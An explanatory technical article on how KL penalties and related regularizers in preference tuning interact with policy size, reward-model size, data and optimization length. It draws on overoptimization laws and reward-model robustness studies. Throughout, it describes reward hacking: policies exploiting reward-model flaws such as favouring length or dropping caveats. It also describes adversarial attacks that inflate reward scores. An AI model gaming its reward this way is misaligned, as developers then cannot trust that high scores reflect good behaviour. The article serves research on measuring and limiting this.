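# Does the value of alignment regularizers grow or shrink with model scale?

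## Preference tuning, its regularizers, and what it means for one to matter more

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to follow instructions by imitating examples. Developers use preference tuning for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tone. The judgments are limited in number and sometimes wrong, and a model can get worse when it is trained too hard to match them. Developers therefore add regularizers, which are terms or rules that restrain the training. The most common one penalizes distance from the model as it was before preference tuning.

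Most published comparisons of regularizers use small models. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the main training methods and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) mapped that method's settings on five models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists open reasoning models with 560 billion and roughly a trillion parameters. A developer who applies a setting from the small models to the large ones extrapolates by a factor of forty or more in parameter count. It is not obvious whether the setting should go up or down, or whether the regularizer is still worth using.

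### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference tuning uses a set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator or another language model. These datasets have grown. According to Lambert, OpenAI drew the comparisons for InstructGPT from 33,000 prompts in 2022, while Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million pairs.

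In the classic method, developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between numbers and judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

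P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means even chances, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A reward model incurs a loss of 0.31 on a pair if it scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores that response 1 point below. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

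The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. It writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This process repeats for thousands of rounds without further human judgment.

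The weakness of the procedure is that the reward model only approximates the judge. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving extra points for length, even at lengths no judge ever considered. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe this case and report observing policies that wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. To measure the effect without paying for large numbers of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and optimized policies against the smaller models' scores, the proxy reward. The gold reward at first rose with the proxy reward, then fell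 while the proxy reward kept rising. This second phase is called overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues fitted simple laws to its course.

### The KL penalty

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and train the policy to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

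Here π is the policy and ref is the reference model. KL(π ‖ ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) over responses generated by the policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β is the KL strength. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets the reward move it further away. A run's KL budget is the divergence it reaches or the maximum its developers allow. According to Lambert's *Regularization*, the KL penalty was still the most popular regularizer in 2026.

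Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a policy optimized only for reward can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Only the first reason depends on flaws in the reward model.

The objective has an exact solution, which takes three steps to reach. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is the policy's average of r − β log(π/ref). Taking out a factor of −β turns this into −β times the average of log( π / (ref × exp(r/β)) ). The product ref × exp(r/β) does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its own sum Z(x) makes it one. What remains is −β times the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, plus β log Z(x), on which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence is never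 negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

π(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β.

When two responses to a prompt differ in reward by 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference model writes the higher-scoring response once for every thousand times it writes the other, the ratio becomes 2.7 to a thousand at β = 1, so the response remains rare. At β = 0.1 the ratio becomes 22 to 1 in its favour. With only these two responses in play, the KL divergence is about 0.001 nats in the first case and 6.4 in the second. The weaker penalty produces a large improvement if the reward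 model scored the rare response correctly, but if the score was a mistake, the policy now usually gives the wrongly favoured response.

The number of parameters does not appear in this solution, so scale can affect the penalty only through the reference model, the reward model and the point where training stops. A larger policy normally comes with a larger reference model, which gives good responses a higher probability from the start. A larger reward model supplies a different r. In practice, training stops well before the exact optimum, at a point that depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how readily the policy learns.

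### Direct preference optimization, trust regions and label smoothing

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. If the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), then the reward must equal β log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The troublesome sum Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

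loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x)/ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x)/ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference model, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The KL strength β determines how large a gap between the two log-ratios is needed to represent a given preference. A 73% preference requires a gap of 1/β nats, which is 1 nat at β = 1. At β = 0.02, a typical value in recent experiments, the gap is 50 nats.

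DPO restrains the policy less than this suggests. When every pair carries a single label, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss, so the learning rate and the length of training also affect how far the policy drifts. Lambert notes that the best β in DPO depends on the model and the data. Reference-free methods such as SimPO omit the reference model from the loss.

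A trust region, the first of two other regularizers that don't limit total drift from the reference model, limits how far one update can move the policy from its recent version. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for preference tuning, enforces such a limit by clipping, which removes a response's contribution to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

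Label smoothing addresses errors in the comparisons by assigning a small probability ε, the label smoothing rate, to the opposite of each recorded preference. Widening the gap between the two responses then lowers the loss only up to a point, which limits the damage from a wrong label.

### Four kinds of scale

"Larger scale" can refer to at least four quantities, and a regularizer may respond differently to each.

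- Policy size is the number of parameters in the model that preference tuning adjusts.
- Reward-model size is the number of parameters in the model that supplies the scores.
- Preference data is the number of comparisons behind the reward model or, in DPO, behind the policy directly.
- Amount of optimization is how far training pushes the policy towards the reward.

In industrial practice, the policy, the reward model and the data tend to grow together, which makes it hard to credit a result to any one of them. Gao and colleagues varied them separately. They used reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters with the policy fixed at 1.2 billion, varied the amount of data with the reward model fixed at 12 million, and compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion under the same reward model. They point out that an earlier study by Anthropic researchers had enlarged the policy and the reward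 model together. A trend in such a study could come from either model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also varied the two separately, with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. A judge is a language model that picks the better of two stories. The study used an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to label. Ordinary DPO doesn't allow this separation, because one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model.

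The amount of optimization is the hardest of the four to measure. The number of training steps is an unreliable measure because a step with a high learning rate does more than a step with a low one. KL divergence works well for comparing runs of the same method, but it can mislead when the methods differ. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, the policy writes n responses and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's parameters. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing among 60,000 responses gives only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for a comparable effect, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty this divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They add that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour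 a great deal. Two runs with the same KL divergence have therefore not necessarily undergone equal optimization.

### Benefit, best strength and sensitivity

The value of a regularizer is ambiguous too. Three measures of it are worth keeping apart:

- Benefit is the gain from using the regularizer at its best setting over leaving it out.
- Best strength is the setting that works best.
- Sensitivity is the cost of a wrong setting, here the gap between the best and the worst setting tested.

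The figures below are invented. They show scores out of 100 for a small and a large model under three strengths of the KL penalty and with no penalty.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50 | 66 |
| β = 0.01 | 56 | 70 |
| β = 0.03 | 60 | 64 |
| β = 0.1 | 57 | 58 |
| Benefit | 10 | 4 |
| Best strength | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity | 4 | 12 |

As the model grows, the penalty's benefit falls from 10 points to 4, its best strength falls to a third, and sensitivity triples. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the penalty matters less at scale or that it matters more, depending on which measure they chose. If a developer tunes β on the small model and copies the value, 0.03, to the large one, the large model scores 64, which is worse than using no penalty.

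Few real experiments provide all three measures. Mahadik and colleagues varied β and the learning rate together. For their model of 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, which implies that the best version would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO training improved the model by only 176 points over its starting point, and the worst combinations left it below that starting point. Performance at this size therefore depends heavily on the two settings together, but the 295-point gap alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from β and how much from the learning rate.

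The 176-point improvement measures the benefit of the entire DPO stage, not of the penalty alone. DPO has no clean setting for "no penalty", because at β = 0 the loss is the same for every policy and the model learns nothing. To estimate the benefit of the reference model, researchers have to compare DPO with a reference-free method, which usually differs in other ways too.

To compare settings across model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues use a normalized regret:

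regret = (best score − chosen score) / (best score − worst score)

Regret is 0 for the best configuration tested and 1 for the worst. In the invented table, copying β = 0.03 to the large model gives a regret of (70 − 64)/(70 − 58) = 0.5 among the three penalized settings. Normalizing this way makes models with different score ranges comparable, but it hides how large those ranges are. A regret of 0.5 is a loss of 6 points on the large model but would be a loss of only 2 on the small one.

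All of these quantities also depend on what the evaluation measures. For the same 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate on chat benchmarks was one-fifth of the best rate on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning, although the best β was 0.01 on both.

### Why equal β need not mean equal restraint

When two teams train models of different sizes and both report β = 0.05, they have often applied different amounts of restraint.

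The first reason is the units of the reward. In the solution above, β appears only in the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models may rank every pair of responses the same way but spread their scores more or less widely. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and a gap of 2 by about 485 million.

In principle, the Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of reward, since a gap of 1 should correspond to a 73% preference, but a trained reward model's scores can be far from this scale. If the labels are perfectly consistent, a reward model that already orders every pair correctly can lower its loss further just by scaling up its scores. Gao and colleagues had this problem because they always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, and they rescaled the proxy scores afterwards to correct for it. A larger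 reward model that separates the pairs more cleanly would tend to scale up its scores more, and the same β would then restrain the policy less.

Researchers deal with the problem by adopting conventions for scaling rewards. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes training runs on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, each with its own reward model. Before training, the researchers scored the initial model's responses to all training prompts and used the mean and standard deviation of those scores to put the rewards on a common scale. Only dividing by the standard deviation affects how strongly the regularizer restrains the policy, since subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor to PPO, instead normalizes rewards within each group of responses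 to the same prompt. The reward scale therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and small differences count for more when the responses score nearly alike.

OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a more direct approach. The researchers targeted a KL budget, choosing the KL strength β ad hoc to bring the divergence into a range they considered reasonable. They used 0.02 for most runs. No deeper rule has replaced such conventions, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists principled criteria for choosing temperature parameters, the role β plays here, as an open problem.

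Response length is the other reason. A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response, but the KL divergence adds up over the response's tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in). If the model drifts by 0.02 nats per token, the divergence is 2 nats over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 1,000. At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.2 reward points for the short response and 2 for the long one. Unless longer responses also have a wider spread of rewards, the penalty restrains a model that writes long responses more per token than one that writes short responses.

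*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly along simple features such as length, so models of different sizes trained on the same comparisons may write answers of different lengths. Longer responses also increase an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, so the experiments in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) divide the bonus by length. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, while DPO adds them up, so SimPO's coefficient is not comparable with DPO's β.

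A finding that large models work best with a smaller β is weak evidence about how much restraint they need, unless the study also reports the scale of the rewards and the divergence each run reached. Tuning β separately at each model size gives a sounder comparison of the regularizer's benefit, but little insight into why the best value changed.

### Two opposing arguments

Two plausible arguments lead to opposite predictions about whether the KL penalty and related regularizers matter more or less as models grow. They conflict less than they seem to, because the first depends on the size of the reward model and how good a large policy is at the start, while the second depends on what a capable policy does under prolonged optimization. Both arguments mainly concern benefit, and neither establishes how the best strength or sensitivity changes with scale.

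The argument that the value of restraint shrinks with scale runs as follows.

1. Restraint is valuable mainly because it keeps the policy among responses that the reward model scores accurately.
2. Larger reward models are better proxies, so their scores remain accurate further from the reference model.
3. Larger policies give better responses at the outset and need smaller changes to reach a given quality.
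4. Therefore training at larger scale meets fewer errors over a shorter distance, and restraint prevents less harm.

The second premise has the best support. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust to optimization, and Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges could improve a 4-billion-parameter policy even when the judge was larger than the policy. But accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably indicate a good proxy. In Raychev and colleagues' study, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with them peaked at a lower gold rating than policies trained with judges that answered immediately.

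The third premise fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. But a smaller gain is easier to erase, so it does not follow that mistakes become less harmful. The first premise omits the penalty's other purpose, preserving variety, which would remain even with a perfect reward.

The opposing argument, that the value of restraint grows, starts from the flaws that remain.

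1. Every learned reward has flaws, in the sense that some poor responses receive high scores.
2. Optimizing an abler policy turns up more of these flaws, including some that a weaker policy would never reach.
3. Developers optimize larger models for longer.
4. Therefore unrestrained training does more damage at larger scale, and restraint prevents more of it.

The second premise matters most here, but there is little direct evidence for it. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which is evidence against the premise. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

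The third premise is true of recent practice. Lambert describes rapid growth in the computation developers spend on reinforcement learning, but much of it goes into tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and no learned reward model is needed. Many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty for these longer runs because such rewards are less prone to overoptimization. Longer optimization makes regularization more valuable only to the extent that the reward has flaws the model can exploit.

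## How the size and data of the reward model change the restraint needed

The argument that restraint loses value with scale depends on a better reward model letting a policy move further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, before the gold reward turns down. To test this, researchers have to find the divergence at which the gold reward peaks with each reward model, or the KL penalty strength that works best with each. Showing that larger reward models train better policies is not enough, since they could do that at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues located the peaks in 2022, and later studies start from their results.

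### The overoptimization laws

To test the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the comparisons they had labelled with their gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They left out two even smaller proxies, which did little better than guessing.

They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n sampling and once by reinforcement learning with PPO. The reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so restraint in these experiments means stopping at a chosen divergence. (In a separate test, a penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping did.) The gold reward followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

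best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The initial policy's average reward counts as zero. The gain coefficient a determines how fast the gold reward rises, and the decay coefficient b determines how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both coefficients are fitted separately for each of the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt (about 6 nats), then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000 responses (about 10 nats). The law for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

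Larger proxies had a smaller *b* under both methods. In best-of-n sampling, *a* also changed with size, but in reinforcement learning a single value of *a* fitted every proxy, so size affected only *b*. The trends were roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered *b* by about the same amount. This cannot continue forever, because *b* would eventually reach zero and the law would then place no limit on useful optimization.

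Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with two kinds of error. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, optimizing the score selects partly for noise. When both are normally distributed, the real share of the proxy's gain is the gold reward's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, 80% of the gain is real. This kind of noise slows the improvement but never reverses it, so it gives no reason to stop early. The reversal comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as the overlong answers mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to these failures and interpret its decline with size as a gain in robustness. On this account, a larger reward model makes less of the error that restraint protects against.

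### How far the best budget moves

The law for reinforcement learning has a single peak. Its slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when

log d = a/b − 1

At the peak, a − b·log d equals b, so the gold reward is b·d. The best KL budget is d², or exp(2a/b − 2). Small changes in b have large effects because b is in the denominator of an exponent. The values below are invented, with a = 1 for both proxies.

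| | Weaker proxy (b = 0.30) | Better proxy (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best d | 10.3 | 20.1 |
| Best KL budget, in nats | 106 | 403 |
| Gold reward at a KL of 106 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Gold reward at a KL of 403 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Lowering b by a sixth nearly quadruples the best budget and raises the peak gold reward by about 60%. Around these values, each 1% reduction in b raises the best budget by 7 or 8%. The exact figures depend on the logarithm in the law, but the best budget is also highly sensitive to b under another form that Gao and colleagues tried, d(a − b·d^γ). Their best fits had a small exponent γ. With γ = 0.2, for example, lowering b by a sixth would multiply the best budget by about six.

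The best budget changes much less for best-of-n sampling. Its law peaks at d = a/(2b), so with the same invented coefficients the best budget rises only from 2.8 to 4 nats. If both laws hold, a developer who improves a reward model can therefore loosen the restraint on a reinforcement-learning run far more than on a best-of-n search.

By the table's figures, a developer who keeps the old budget of 106 nats after switching to the better proxy still gets 4.3 of the available 5.0 points. Applying the looser budget to the weaker proxy causes a larger loss, with the gold reward falling from 3.1 to 2.0. If b is uncertain, stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late.

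The law also implies that a better proxy stretches the gold reward curve without changing its shape, so overshooting the best KL budget by a given factor always loses the same fraction of the peak gain. If x is a run's d divided by the best d for its proxy, the gold reward is x(1 − log x) times its peak, whatever a and b are. At four times the best KL budget (x = 2), the policy keeps 61% of the peak gain, and at 7.4 times the best budget it keeps none.

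If training without restraint always ends at a KL of 403, the weaker proxy loses over a third of its peak gain and the better proxy loses nothing, so restraint has no value with the better proxy. But if developers train longer with the better proxy, runs could end at four times the best KL budget for each proxy. Both would then lose 39% of their peak gain, and the absolute loss would grow from 1.2 points with the weaker proxy to 1.9 with the better one. Larger reward models reduce the benefit of restraint only if the amount of optimization grows more slowly than the best budget.

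These calculations also share the experiment's limits. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and caution that other settings might produce different trends. Their gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the recorded judgments and what people want. The laws give the best divergence, but a developer still has to find the β that produces it.

### A weaker penalty for a larger reward model

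Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on β in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter policy from the open Tülu 2 family against a reward model of either 13 or 70 billion parameters. They trained both reward models on the same set of about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's preferences. They then tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks, which covered areas including mathematics, programming, truthfulness and safety.

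Lowering β, the strength of the penalty, sharply reduced the average score with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but did much less harm with the 70-billion-parameter one. Among values from 0.01 to 0.05, the best was 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger, about a third lower. The listed trials don't include β = 0, so they don't show how much the penalty's benefit changed.

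This result points in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' result, with reward models more than twenty times as large, but it compares only two reward models. Ivison and colleagues also did not normalize the rewards, so a difference in score scale could account for part of the drop in β, although they found their PPO runs fairly insensitive to that scale.

The best β also varied with the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the policy's responses with those of another model, the win rate was highest at the lowest β, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell at low β. Ivison and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that both reward models imitate GPT-4's judgments, so optimizing harder against them brings responses closer to what GPT-4 prefers. An evaluation that nearly matches the proxy will show little overoptimization.

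The larger reward model raised the final policy's average score only slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because GSM8K accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The gap was wider in best-of-n sampling with 16 responses per prompt, where the policy stays fixed. There, the larger reward model improved the starting model's average by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. For PPO, the 70-billion-parameter model mainly made β easier to tune.

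Raychev and colleagues provide a weaker test of the same idea in their online DPO runs. They kept β at 0.02 for every judge, so their results don't show whether larger judges work best with a smaller β, but they recorded when the gold rating peaked. The runs trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for about 460 steps. With judges that reasoned before answering, the policy peaked around step 320 for the 4-billion judge, and at steps 460 and 440 for the 8- and 14-billion judges. A larger usable budget would produce later peaks like these. Judges that answered immediately showed no clear shift, with peaks at steps 420, 460 and 430 in the same order of size. Many of these peaks are so close to the end that longer runs might have moved them, and each comes from a single run.

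### How much budget the preference data supports

Training on more comparisons can also improve a reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a 12-million-parameter proxy, more data produced higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though the trends in a and b were less clean than those for size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons produced the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially. Past the threshold, larger proxies generally gained more from additional data, but the threshold was not much lower for them.

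Fresh comparisons can also help during training. Developers sometimes pause to collect judgments on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect by assuming that a and b stay the same in each round and that the values of d add up across rounds. With k rounds, the gold reward becomes d(a − b·log d + b·log k). This moves the peak to k times the original d, so the best total KL budget grows by a factor of k². Two rounds would raise the invented budget of 106 nats to about 425. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds, because the law breaks down over very short distances.

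Unlike the results above, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for the KL budget that a given dataset can support, though only for an idealized case. In that case, the gain in gold reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

In their model, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The researchers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the starting policy is also independent of them. The trained policy can depend on the comparisons in any way, as long as its average divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its gain then has two upper bounds.

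The KL budget sets one of them. Choosing the best of N equally likely responses uses log N nats, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among about e^K responses. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which is σ√(2K) when N = e^K. Aouad and colleagues prove the limit formally, using an inequality from information theory that bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

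The data set the other ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a typical prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, whose expected reward is therefore just the average. Even with an unlimited budget, the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Together the ceilings give

gain ≤ σ√( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

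Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses gives the group's full ranking, and a policy that selects from this ranking achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, though the noise can require a larger M.

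This suggests setting the budget K near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's information unused, while a larger one lets the policy diverge further than the data can guide it. If p is 1%, the formula gives 6.9 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.2 for a million. Ten times the data therefore adds only 2.3 nats and raises the ceiling on the gain from about 3.7σ to 4.3σ.

The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, so it does not depend on the size of the reward model. In this idealized setting, a larger reward model can extract more from the data but cannot raise the limit the data impose. Real responses resemble one another, however, and a large pretrained model may generalize better from one prompt to the next. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a crude measure of such generalization. Because p appears with M inside the logarithm, generalizing ten times as well would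 have the same effect as ten times the data, adding 2.3 nats.

This logarithmic growth looks hard to reconcile with the steep effect of b in Gao and colleagues' law. Much of the difference comes from how much a policy achieves per nat of KL divergence. The theorem assumes a policy that uses its divergence as efficiently as possible, whereas Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect. A PPO run therefore cannot use log(pM) as its KL target.

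The theorem also differs from practice past the best budget, where its ceiling flattens but actual gold reward falls. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response unlike anything in the data gets an average score. A policy that optimizes this proxy never loses gold reward in expectation as K increases. Trained reward models often give unfamiliar responses high scores instead, which is why gold reward falls. A KL penalty is therefore useful mostly because it compensates for unjustified confidence. If larger reward models gave unfamiliar responses less inflated scores, the penalty could become less useful even without more data.

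Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and increased the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. On 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 responses, they measured the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. They optimized by best-of-n and by policy tilting, which applies the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective to the sampled responses without training a policy.

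With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve fit about as well for the larger proxies and under policy tilting, and slightly less well when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. This is strong evidence for slow growth within this range. The evidence for the square root is weaker because, for the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation with noiseless labels and fit slightly better than √(log M) with noisy ones.

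The published fits describe the height of the peak, not the budget at which it occurs, so they support the advice on K only indirectly. Choosing among 8,192 responses produces a KL divergence of at most about 8 nats, less than in many reinforcement-learning runs. The gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined. The main limitation is that neither method updates a policy's parameters. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

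### Size alone does not make a reward model robust

The proxies in Gao and colleagues' size experiment shared an architecture and a training set, but the reward models that developers can download differ in much more than size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that parameter count is also an ambiguous measure of capability, because efficient pretraining increases a model's parameters and its training text together.

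*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs that each contain a sound response and a flawed one designed to get a high score. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the sound responses, and a language model rewrote each one with a single defect, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning. The rewrites were almost the same length as the originals, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the models' errors on these pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general-purpose benchmark. The researchers held out 967 pairs for testing and grouped them into 13 types of flaw. Random guessing would score 50%.

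| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Sound response preferred | Worst of the 13 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 | 71.8% | 40.0% |
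| InternLM2-reward | 20 | 79.9% | 61.4% |

Within the InternLM2 family, the score rises with size, from 70% to 80%. But the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 12 points, and the 20-billion model scores lower than a 3-billion one. Averages also hide severe weaknesses. One 3-billion model preferred the sound response in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed version had lost its caveats, while the 0.6-billion model did so in 71%. A developer who chose β from the parameter count would give the two 8-billion models the same value, despite the gap between their scores.

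Deliberate attacks give similar results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from one family, all trained on 26 million preference pairs. In one group of attacks, a search program made as many as 512 small edits to a rejected response to try to make it outscore the preferred one. In another, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and checked whether its score went up. The inserted sentences raised the score more often as the models grew, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust across attacks.

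A weakness in the reward model doesn't always call for a stronger KL penalty. Responses garbled by hundreds of edits are extremely improbable under the reference model, so a policy that regularly produced them would diverge far from it, and even a weak penalty discourages that. Deleting a caveat changes only a few words. If the reference model already leaves caveats out fairly often, a policy can learn to omit them habitually while diverging by only a few nats, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this would also block most useful changes. The reward models that fail on RewardHackBench may therefore need better training more than a larger β.

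Developers also can't rely on accuracy on fixed pairs, because a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy, as Raychev and colleagues' comparison of judges suggested. Ivison and colleagues trained a second 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mixture of datasets. It scored 79.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 61.0% for the version trained on UltraFeedback alone and 73.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the UltraFeedback version. Raychev and colleagues also found this within a single training run, where a reasoning judge saved at step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the same judge at step 300, with 82.3%.

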